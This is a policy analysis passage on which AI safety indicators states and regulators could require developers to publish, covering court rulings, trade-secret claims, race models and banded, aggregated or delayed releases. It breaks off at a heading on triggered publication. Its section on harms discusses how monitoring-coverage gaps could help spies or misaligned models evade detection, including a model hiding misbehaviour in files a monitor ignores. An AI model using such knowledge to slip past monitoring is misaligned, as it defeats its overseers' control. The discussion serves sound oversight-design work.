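A Ninth Circuit climate decision of 9 November 2026 suggests which figures a state may require companies to publish. California had required large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and others to publish reports on how climate change threatens their business. The court let the state demand figures for a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys. It held that the state probably could not demand estimates of emissions by suppliers and customers, or the climate-risk reports, which it regarded as subjective predictions on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

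By this reasoning, a quarterly table of measured AI indicators may be easier to defend than the narrative risk assessments that SB 53 already requires. Bea made a similar distinction in the Oregon case, in a partial dissent that would have struck down the duty to explain a price rise but accepted the duties to report the price itself and the drug's revenue.

However, the drug-price ruling treated the reports as commercial speech because they concerned products on sale. Three of the AI indicators concern models in internal use, some of which the developer may never sell. A state would have to justify disclosure by the needs of a different audience, such as investors, whose need for accurate data helped to justify requiring emissions figures. It would also need evidence that publication works, since the Ninth Circuit faulted California for offering no evidence that reporting suppliers' and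 customers' emissions would reduce those emissions. A state defending AI indicators could cite the studies of hospitals and mines, but only by analogy.

### xAI's suit against California

The main test for AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their systems, covering 12 topics such as the sources of the data and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models released since 2022.

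xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A day after suing, the company published a summary of its own, which it said revealed no trade secrets.

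In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data transparency law (AB2013) while xAI's challenge proceeds. The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets. PPC Land reports that the company argued in general terms that differences between datasets matter competitively, but did not say that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, argues that this makes it harder for xAI to show that compliance requires giving away anything valuable. Sokhansanj adds that the law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI, because a company can claim stronger expectations of secrecy for work it did before the rule existed.

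The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal noted that courts generally apply strict scrutiny to duties to inform the public directly, unless the information is commercial speech. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point.

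xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. By 28 November it had not ruled, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The district court has paused its own proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. It is a hard question for any disclosure law whose main justification is that the public would find the information useful.

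The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that the courts would probably favour the state. The climate decision supports his forecast, because the court accepted that a state can make a company publish facts about its own operations. SB 53 is also less vulnerable than AB 2013 to a trade-secret claim, because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

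### How do companies use trade-secret exemptions?

Fracking, which releases oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock, is the best-known evidence of what companies withhold when the law lets them protect trade secrets. In 2010, US states began requiring operators to disclose the chemicals they use, mostly on a public website called FracFocus. The EPA's *Analysis of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Data* (2015) found that operators had withheld 11% of ingredient records as confidential, and that more than 70% of forms had at least one withheld record. Konschnik and Dayalu (2016), in *Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals Reporting*, examined about 96,000 forms filed up to April 2015 and found that operators had withheld 16.5% of records. The two analyses covered different periods and may not be strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that operators became more open over time.

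Some of these secrets were worth protecting. In *Learning by Viewing?*, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018) studied shale gas wells whose chemical recipes regulators had recorded before the public could see them. After the recipes were published, they became more alike, companies that chose carefully whom to copy drilled more productive wells, and innovation declined. A developer's training methods would be useful to competitors in much the same way, but an AI incident count would not.

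Trade-secret claims can accumulate quickly, as they have under Oregon's drug-price law. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report. The total had passed 10,500 by December 2023, according to the industry's own account of a state report. The state can release a trade secret in the public interest but, as of the 2025 ruling, had never disclosed anything that a company had claimed as one. Some of the claims must be sound, since the reports cover manufacturing costs and profits, but companies have little reason to claim less when officials never use their power to disclose.

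Chemical makers behaved similarly under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95% of the notices companies submitted for new chemicals contained information they claimed was confidential. At the time, companies generally did not have to justify a claim when they made it, and most claims had no expiry date.

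### How can a regulator discipline these claims?

Since Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016, companies must justify most confidentiality claims in writing when they file them, and most claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The EPA must review nearly all claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. The law also generally bars companies from keeping health and safety studies secret. A legislature could likewise bar companies from claiming the AI incident count as a trade secret, which would be simpler than judging each claim.

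A written justification would be most useful if it had to name what a rival could do with the figure. In xAI's suit, Judge Bernal faulted the company for "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), and a regulator could reject similarly vague claims. A developer could easily explain how a rival would use its internal compute share, but it would struggle to justify withholding monitoring coverage without arguing that the figure looks bad.

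Time limits suit AI better than chemicals because AI secrets lose their value sooner. Ten years would be too long for compute figures that may be harmless to disclose after two model releases. If the regulator sets a shorter limit before it collects the figures, companies will know the terms when they submit them, as Monsanto did after 1978.

Someone also has to see the unredacted original, which no official routinely does under SB 53. The law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) warns developers that excessive redaction could undercut their disclosures, but a company has little reason to worry if nobody reads the redacted passages. Oregon's officials do see the originals and still release nothing, so a reviewer also needs a duty to rule on each confidentiality claim by a deadline. The workload would be manageable for AI indicators. Eight developers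 each filing six indicators a quarter would produce fewer than 200 filings a year, compared with thousands of claims in Oregon.

### Contracts with other companies

Some of the information behind an indicator may belong to someone else. Developers license data from other companies and hire outside firms to test their models, usually under agreements that forbid each side from revealing the other's confidential information. Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, argues that SB 53 could force developers to choose between breaking those agreements and risking penalties for redacting too much.

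SB 53's redaction rule protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets" and does not mention anyone else's. It also applies only to documents that developers publish, so a developer probably cannot redact a partner's information in what it sends to the state. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law compels, but Martinez notes that some disclosures under SB 53 are discretionary and so may fall outside that exception. A developer could argue that other laws require it to redact a partner's secrets, but it would not know how much redaction a court would accept.

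Confidentiality agreements are a real obstacle to disclosing full risk assessments but a small one for the six indicators. Incident counts and shares of computing power describe the developer's own operations. Safeguard failure rates and dangerous-capability results are the most likely to cause trouble, because an outside firm may own the test questions and may have agreed to the work on condition that the results stay private. Martinez recommends that developers rewrite their agreements to allow safety disclosures that the law requires or permits. Legislators could help by requiring developers to file each indicator, since confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for disclosures required by law.

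## When could publishing an indicator cause harm?

Publishing an indicator could help attackers, and it could push rival developers to move faster or take less care. A number alone gives attackers little help, but the explanation readers need to interpret it can give them much more. The effect on rivals depends mostly on what they already know, so figures about unreleased models matter more than figures about products on sale.

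Such dangers are called information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines them as risks that come from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard needs no detail, since a capable engineer who knows that a fission bomb works also knows that an effort to build one can succeed. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public, because an adversary with many possible ways to do harm gains from learning which ones are promising.

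Bostrom also classified information hazards by who gains. Information can help an enemy who wants to do harm or a competitor who may only want to win. The paper does not weigh these harms against the benefits of openness, so calling a figure an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

### What would an attacker learn?

A developer reporting on a safeguard can publish a specific weakness, a method or a failure rate. Attackers can use a specific weakness, such as the exact wording that defeats a filter, from the moment it is published until the developer fixes it. A method, meaning how the safeguard works or how testers attacked it, helps attackers find a weakness faster. A failure rate, such as 2% of test attempts getting past the safeguard, mainly shows them how long that search might take.

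Charnock and colleagues also distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. They think describing a monitoring system or a filter could reveal a specific vulnerability, but describing alignment practices generally will not.

Publishing a failure rate can help an attacker choose a target, even if no other details are published. Suppose every developer ran the same test, and one had a safeguard failure rate of 0.5% and another a rate of 5%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to succeed against the first model and 20 against the second. Common tests would let the public compare developers, but attackers could use the same comparison to find the easiest target.

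Publishing a ranking of released models does modest harm, because attackers can already test the models themselves and compare notes. Some models are free to download, so users can remove their safeguards altogether. A public ranking would also give the lowest-ranked developer a strong reason to improve. Attackers would learn more from figures about internal use, because they cannot test a model that never leaves the company.

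| Indicator | What an attacker could learn from the figure | Could the attacker find out anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident count | Which developer struggles to control or secure its models | Partly, from the press and from victims |
| Safeguard failure rate | Whose model is easiest to misuse | Mostly, by trying released models |
| Monitoring coverage | How likely a spy, a dishonest employee or a misbehaving model is to go unnoticed | Hardly |
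| Dangerous-capability results | Which model is most worth misusing or stealing | Mostly for released models, hardly for others |
| Internal compute share | Almost nothing | Hardly |
| Expert review share | How likely a malicious change to the training pipeline is to escape a human expert | Hardly |

Monitoring coverage is the hardest case, because it is also one of the figures that the public could use best. If a developer published that it monitors 60% of its agents' activity, a spy would learn that there is a gap but not where it is. Naming the agents that make up the other 40% would reveal the location, but readers need that information to judge whether 60% is good enough. The NRC faced a similar problem with reactor security and publishes only whether a plant is green or "greater than green".

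AI models may also read published indicators, since models learn from text on the web and agents can search it. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of safeguards could help human adversaries and also misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. A model that had read that a monitor ignores a certain kind of file could hide its misbehaviour in those files. The monitor's coverage figure alone would help it much less. Keeping the details off the web is only a partial defence, since an agent that works inside the company may be able to read the monitoring code.

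*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed risk models, which estimate how a hazard could lead to harm. Participants favoured a similar division, with general insights shared widely and detailed scenarios and parameters kept for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested that a risk model's structure may often be more useful to outsiders than its exact values, which can be more sensitive. For most of the six indicators, by contrast, the value is fairly safe to publish and the description of how the safeguards work is the sensitive part.

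### The cryptography findings of 2026

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found specific, serious weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, then published a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer federal encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to such encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

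OpenAI and Anthropic warned the public about cryptography flaws their models found, without giving the details. The companies will not publish their methods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). They also did not name any affected algorithm or say exactly when the flaws were discovered, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

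This silence is reasonable because, although a company can often patch a software bug in days, a flaw in the underlying mathematics remains until everyone who relies on it has switched to something else. Until then, anyone who learned the method could use it against hospitals, banks and governments that had not switched.

Partial disclosure caused problems too. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief reports that a separate NSA notice on the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The warning also created what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because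 hostile intelligence services now know that AI can find such weaknesses. Without a warning, however, few organisations would have hurried to switch.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication mainly helped the people who design such schemes.

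Some cryptographers worry that caution about publishing will turn into caution about research. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues for careful disclosure without slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, thinks stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), Goldwasser thinks the recent findings do not show that current encryption is failing but do add to the case for adaptable defences. If others will eventually find the same weakness, secrecy only gives defenders more time, which helps only if they use it.

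The details of a finding like this would give an attacker a usable method against systems that belong to other people, who cannot fix them quickly. An indicator, by contrast, is a number that summarises the developer's own conduct and can be recalculated every quarter. It does not help anyone break into a system.

Even a published count could sometimes inform attackers. For example, a developer could publish the number of serious weaknesses its models had found in other people's systems that quarter. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a rise from 11 to 12, but a rise from zero to one would show them that such weaknesses exist in a field where nobody had thought they did. Delaying publication briefly would deal with most of that problem.

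### Could knowing more make rivals less careful?

Rival developers might respond to a published figure by taking more risk. The best-known formal model of this worry is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus e to each loser, where e measures enmity, so when e is 1, a loser finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

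For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings that differ in what the teams know.

If neither team knows either team's capability, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would raise the team's chance of winning and then causing a disaster by the same amount. Neither team gains by cutting safety, so both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

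If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level equal to half that capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster if it wins. Weak teams take the most risk, but the stronger team always wins. The winner's capability averages 1.33 and its safety level 0.67, so the overall risk is 33%.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the follower could beat that with a safety level just under 0.2. Losing is worth nothing to the follower, so it would accept a success rate of almost 20%. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, so that the follower could win only by dropping every precaution. The leader then wins with a 70% risk of disaster,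 compared with 25% if it had not known its rival's capability. Across all possible pairs of teams, the risk averages 42% when both capabilities are known.

Their formulas give different rankings for other values.

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

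When µ is 10, capability counts for far more than skipped precautions. Teams that know only their own strength then take risks only if they are weak, and a weak team wins only if both are weak, which is rare. If teams know each other's strength, they take risks whenever they are closely matched, even if both are strong. In the last row, openness is safer because most teams are weak enough to skip precautions when they don't know their rival's strength, and openness lets a team with a clear lead take fewer risks.

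Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, but no policy could make developers forget how good their own models are. The practical choice is between the second and third columns, and which is safer depends on the parameter values and the number of teams. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the number of competitors matters far more than what they know, and the risk is about 67% whether or not they can see one another's capabilities.

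### When does openness make a race safer?

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states to build a dangerous military technology, so a higher score makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The greater the "decisiveness" of the race, the more a lead improves the chance of winning. By the paper's formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20.

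Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In their main numerical example, the threshold is about 6. With open information, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut corners. When luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so the reduced competition between distant rivals has the larger effect.

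They illustrate both effects with historical examples. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The space race followed, and the first American satellite was in orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a similar race. These cases cannot show how often each effect is the stronger one.

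In both models, each side chooses its safety level only once. Real developers can watch one another and respond, which changes the effect of information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They may tacitly agree to hold back, each knowing that if it speeds up, the other will race too.

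This restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide their internal models until release. A firm that can race at twice the speed of safety research and hide a model for six months could gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. When the risk of disaster is moderate, firms hold back only if the time a model can stay hidden is short enough. When the risk is low, they race regardless of what they can see, and when it is high enough, they can hold back even without seeing each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with employee-like access.

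The two kinds of model differ in how information about a rival's progress can be used. In a single round, learning that a rival is close is a reason to gamble, while in a continuing contest the same information can also help each side check that the other is keeping to a safe pace.

### Do these models describe today's developers?

The continuing contest describes frontier AI developers better, because they release new models several times a year and a developer that falls behind can recover with its next model. A one-off race would fit better if one company's models became so good at AI research that nobody could catch up, which some people in the industry think could happen.

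Developers also disclose a lot already. They publish benchmark scores with nearly every release, and rivals can buy access to a released model and test it the same day. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic even published detailed results for its Mythos model before releasing it. Rivals would learn little from a published score for a model on sale, but they could learn much more from a quarterly figure for models still in internal use.

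None of the three models covers what happens when rivals learn about each other's precautions rather than their capabilities. Four of the six indicators (incident counts, safeguard failure rates, monitoring coverage and expert review share) are mainly about precautions or failures. The case against openness in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore does not directly apply to them.

Publishing indicators could still weaken precautions in another way. Charnock and colleagues warn of "marginal risk arguments", in which a developer justifies not improving its own governance by pointing to rivals whose governance is weaker. A developer that monitors 98% of its agents' activity might monitor less after reading that its main rival monitors 60%. A regulator could limit this drop by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, but the models don't include a regulator.

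Expert review share also partly indicates how fast a developer is moving, so rivals that saw it fall might cut their own reviews to keep up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. Participants' position in the race and their opponents' behaviour influenced how much risk they took. The race was short and simplified, and the findings came from exploratory analysis, so they are a reason for concern but don't predict how developers would act.

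### What if secrecy misleads rivals?

Bostrom's definition covers harm from true information, but withholding that information can allow false beliefs to persist, and these can also drive a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this belief pushed the United States into a risky build-up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

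Outsiders have also misjudged AI developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53. A rival that believed the estimates might have bought more computing power than it needed to keep up. Legislators who relied on them could have misjudged which models a rule based on computing power would cover.

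The true figure might not have calmed anyone. It shows that Anthropic's models improved mainly through better algorithms, which gives rivals a reason to look for better algorithms of their own. It also shows that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

The same problem is worse for internal compute share, because rivals cannot work it out from released products. If publishing a shift towards internal use might lead competitors to speed up their own AI research, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting it confidentially to regulators or trusted outsiders. They still consider the overall risk of fuelling a race minimal, because regulators and outside experts would be better able to oversee developers.

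That reassurance works only if the overseers can act on what they read. California receives summaries of internal-use risk but has no power to slow a developer, so a published jump from 30% to 60% could alarm rivals within days while no official could respond. Rivals who see no figure will guess, and the history of missile estimates suggests they may guess high. An embedded evaluator could tell the other developers that a company had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing its exact share.

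## How do banded, aggregated, delayed and tiered releases work?

A regulator can keep a figure confidential and still let the public learn something from it. Designs for doing this differ in who receives the figure, how precise it is, when they receive it, and what triggers the release. A law can combine several of these designs.

| Design | Who receives the figure | How finely | When | What sets off the release |
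|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banded release | Everyone | As a range | Every quarter | The calendar |
| Aggregated release | Everyone | As one figure for all companies | Every quarter | The calendar |
| Delayed release | The regulator, then everyone | In full | After a fixed interval | The calendar |
| Triggered publication | The regulator, then everyone | In full | When the figure crosses a threshold | The figure itself |
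| Tiered disclosure | The public, outside evaluators and the regulator | In more detail at each level | Every quarter | The calendar, or a request from the regulator |

An invented example shows how these types of release compare. Five developers, A to E, report their serious incidents for the same quarter. They define serious incidents the same way and have similar numbers of users, so the counts are comparable. A reports 40, B reports 9, C reports 2, D reports 1 and E reports none.

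### Banded release

Suppose the regulator publishes a colour for each company: green for up to 4 incidents, white for 5 to 24, and yellow for 25 or more. The public would see that A is yellow, B is white and the other three are green, but not whether A had 25 incidents or 400. A newspaper could report the colours, and A's managers would have to explain themselves.

Bands hide changes as well as exact values. B's count could rise from 9 to 24 without changing its colour, and one more incident would then turn it yellow. A would gain nothing in public by cutting its count from 40 to 26 and lose nothing if the count doubled. The regulator could add more bands at the top, but each extra band brings the design closer to publishing the exact count.

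Using fewer bands hides more information. If the regulator copied the NRC's approach to reactor security and published only "green" or "greater than green", A and B would look the same, even though A had more than four times as many incidents.

Companies can aim just below a known boundary. Boundaries also need regular review because they can become too easy to meet, as the NRC's scram threshold probably has.

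Bands are most useful when the exact figure is uncertain. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for assessing AI risk that produces banded risk levels and records the assumptions behind them. A safeguard failure rate could similarly be reported as "between 1% and 5%" instead of "2.3%", because the test may not be precise enough to support the exact figure.

Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they publish data about individual businesses. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer et al., 2025) describes two broad options, which are to publish less detail or to deliberately introduce errors into the data. In the United States, introducing errors has recently become harder. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that limits the protection methods available to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, according to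 *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026). The order makes "coarsening" the preferred method, according to EIG's *A new threat to economic data*. Coarsening means publishing in less detail, as bands do. EIG objects that random error, or "noise", is what allows the Census Bureau to publish detailed employment figures by industry and place.

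That objection matters less for AI developers. Random errors mostly cancel out across thousands of employers, but not across five companies. Noise that turned E's 0 into a 2 and C's 2 into a 0 would reverse the two companies' order. A band is less precise but does not reverse the order.

### Aggregated release

The regulator could instead publish one total for all five developers, which is 52. This doesn't protect A, even though no company is named, because B can subtract its own 9 incidents and learn that A had at most 43. If B also knows from the press that the other three rarely have any, it can be fairly sure that A's count, which is actually 40, is close to 43.

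Hundepool and colleagues would count this as disclosure even though B has only an estimate. They define disclosure as learning something new about another person or organisation from released data, including an estimated value.

Statistical agencies test for this problem with the p-percent rule. A total is too sensitive to publish if:

total − largest contribution − second-largest contribution < p% of the largest contribution

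In the example, 52 − 40 − 9 leaves 3. If p is 10, the right-hand side is 10% of 40, or 4. Since 3 is less than 4, the regulator should not publish the total.

The 3 is the amount by which B overestimates A's count, and the rule requires this error to be at least p percent of the true figure. The rule subtracts the second-largest contribution because the second-largest company can always make the closest estimate of the largest company's count. C, for example, could subtract only its own 2 incidents, so its upper limit for A would be 50, which is 25% too high.

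Simpler tests are less reliable. One common rule requires at least three contributors, and the example passes because four developers had at least one incident. Another rule, which tests whether a single contributor dominates the total, would probably catch this case because developer A accounts for 77% of the incidents.

Agencies usually keep the value of p secret because knowing it can help B work out A's count. Suppose C had reported 3 incidents, making the total 53. The remainder would be 4, which meets the minimum of 4, so the regulator could publish the total. B would subtract its own 9 incidents and know that A had at most 44. But if B knew that p was 10, it would also know that the remainder was at least 10% of A's count. A's count plus 10% could then be no more than 44, so A could have had at most 40 incidents, which is its actual count.

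When a total fails the test, the Census Bureau can print a "D" in place of the number. Totals fail when they have very few contributors or when one or two large ones dominate, and frontier AI will often meet both conditions. Withholding one number may not be enough. If the regulator withheld the quarterly figure of 52 but published a yearly total of 200 and a combined figure of 148 for the other three quarters, anyone could subtract to find the missing quarter. The regulator would have to withhold a second number to protect the first. California's combined yearly report will face the same problem.

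Other published information can also undo the protection. If A announced its own 40 incidents, C could subtract those and its own 2 from the total to learn that B had at most 10. Releasing bands alongside the total would also narrow the possibilities. A's yellow rating alone means 25 incidents or more, but B could combine it with the total of 52 to work out that A had between 31 and 43. A regulator therefore has to check everything it publishes together, along with any figures that companies release themselves.

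Even a total that passes the test hides how each company did, which is most of what makes publication effective. E gets no credit for having no incidents, and A faces no more pressure than anyone else. The Wisconsin hospitals improved because the report showed which of them had done badly. A total can also stay the same while the danger shifts from one company to another. If A's count fell to 20 and B's rose to 29, the industry would still have 52 incidents.

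Aggregating incident counts across companies mostly protects the company the public has most reason to ask about. Aggregation is better suited to figures that would help competitors, such as how far a developer has automated its own research.

### Averages and ratios for automated AI research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI systems have taken over AI development and how this affects progress and human oversight. They rate each measure's sensitivity. Staff surveys on productivity have low sensitivity because the answers are subjective and reveal little to rivals. The distribution of computing power across activities has high sensitivity because it shows a company's resources and how productive its research is. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They suggest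 starting with the distribution of computing power, computing's share of research spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert the research process.

For computing power, Charnock and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that developers publish "normalised" or general summaries. A normalised figure is one that a company has divided by some total, so that it shows proportion but not size. Chan and colleagues' measure of spending is a good example:

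computing's share = (computing costs for AI research and development ÷ total spending on AI research and development) × 100

A developer that spends $8 billion of its $10 billion research budget on computing has the same 80% share as one that spends $800 million of $1 billion, so a rival that sees only the percentage can't tell them apart. A rival with a good estimate of the total budget can work out roughly how much the developer spends on computing, and it may be able to get that estimate from a listed company's accounts.

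The ratio is also hard to interpret. A rise could mean that AI systems are replacing researchers, but Chan and colleagues point out that larger training runs, changes in the price of computing power or waste would also raise it. They suggest reading it together with the distribution of computing power, which would help separate spending on training from spending on running models. But that distribution is more sensitive than the ratio, so the public might receive only the ratio.

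Averages of ratios protect companies better than totals of incidents. If the five developers' internal compute shares average 30% and B's share is 20%, B can work out that the other four average 32.5%, but not which of them has the highest share. No company can dominate a simple average of percentages the way A dominated the total of 52. If the regulator weighted the average by company size, the largest developer would become visible again.

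An average can still reveal information about individual companies when it is close to 0% or 100%. If five companies' shares average 95%, none can be below 75%. Companies may also categorize their computing jobs differently, and an average would hide the inconsistency. As for racing, rivals cannot tell from an average which company has moved computing power to internal use, though they could infer from a sudden rise that at least one has.

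### Delayed release

Delay works well when publication would do harm only for a limited time. The US Federal Reserve lends to banks that need cash, and naming a bank while it is borrowing could panic its depositors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore requires the Fed to publish borrowers' names and loan amounts after a delay. For ordinary loans from its discount window, the delay is about two years. For an emergency lending programme, the Fed publishes the details one year after its authority to run the programme ends. The Fed's chair can release them earlier if that would be in the public interest and would not undermine the lending.

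By the time the Fed names a bank that borrowed from it, the bank has usually repaid the loan or failed, so publicity can no longer cause the panic the law was meant to prevent. Journalists and members of Congress can still judge whether the Fed lent wisely, but it is too late for them or the bank's depositors to do anything about the loan.

Software security researchers use delay for a different purpose, to press companies to fix flaws. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. If the maker meets the deadline, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. In 2025 the team also began to announce each report within a week of making it, naming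 the maker and the product but withholding technical details.

These deadlines would suit newly discovered weaknesses in an AI developer's safeguards. The public would learn at once that a weakness existed, and the developer would have a reason to fix it quickly. The developer couldn't extend the period by keeping quiet. The method fails when nobody can fix the flaw in time, as with the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026.

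A one-year delay would be a poor choice for the incident counts. Suppose A had reported 3 incidents a year earlier and B had reported 4. When A files its 40, those older figures would still be the latest public ones, and A would look slightly safer than B. A business choosing between them could pick A for its safety record.

### What does a year's delay cost?

Frontier AI changes a lot in a year. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, notes that models could barely write code a few years ago. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic expects capabilities to improve rapidly in the coming months.

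A delay would most reduce the usefulness of figures about internal use, because developers use new models internally for much less than a year before releasing them. Maheshwari and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release, but that more recent models have probably had shorter internal periods. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. With a one-year delay, Anthropic's monitoring coverage for the first quarter of 2026 would become public at the end of March 2027, 13 months after staff started using the model and almost a year after its announcement.

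Test scores also become less informative with age. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had already saturated all of the company's cybersecurity tests, so the tests could no longer measure further improvement. A year-old score may come from a test that developers have since abandoned. Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their measures record automation that has already happened, so the time left to respond may have shrunk considerably before a problem shows up, and a long delay in publication would shorten it further.

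The right delay depends on how long a figure stays sensitive. Delaying incident counts by a year loses most of the benefit of publishing them and protects almost nothing, because rivals can do little with the number. Internal compute share stays sensitive mainly until the developer releases the model, so a delay ending then would fit better than a fixed year. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that developers first tell auditors and regulators whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, then tell the public after a short delay.

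A delay tied to release needs a time limit as well, because some models are never released. OpenAI, for example, never meant to release one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. With a limit of, say, six months, the public would eventually see the figure for those models.

### Triggered publication

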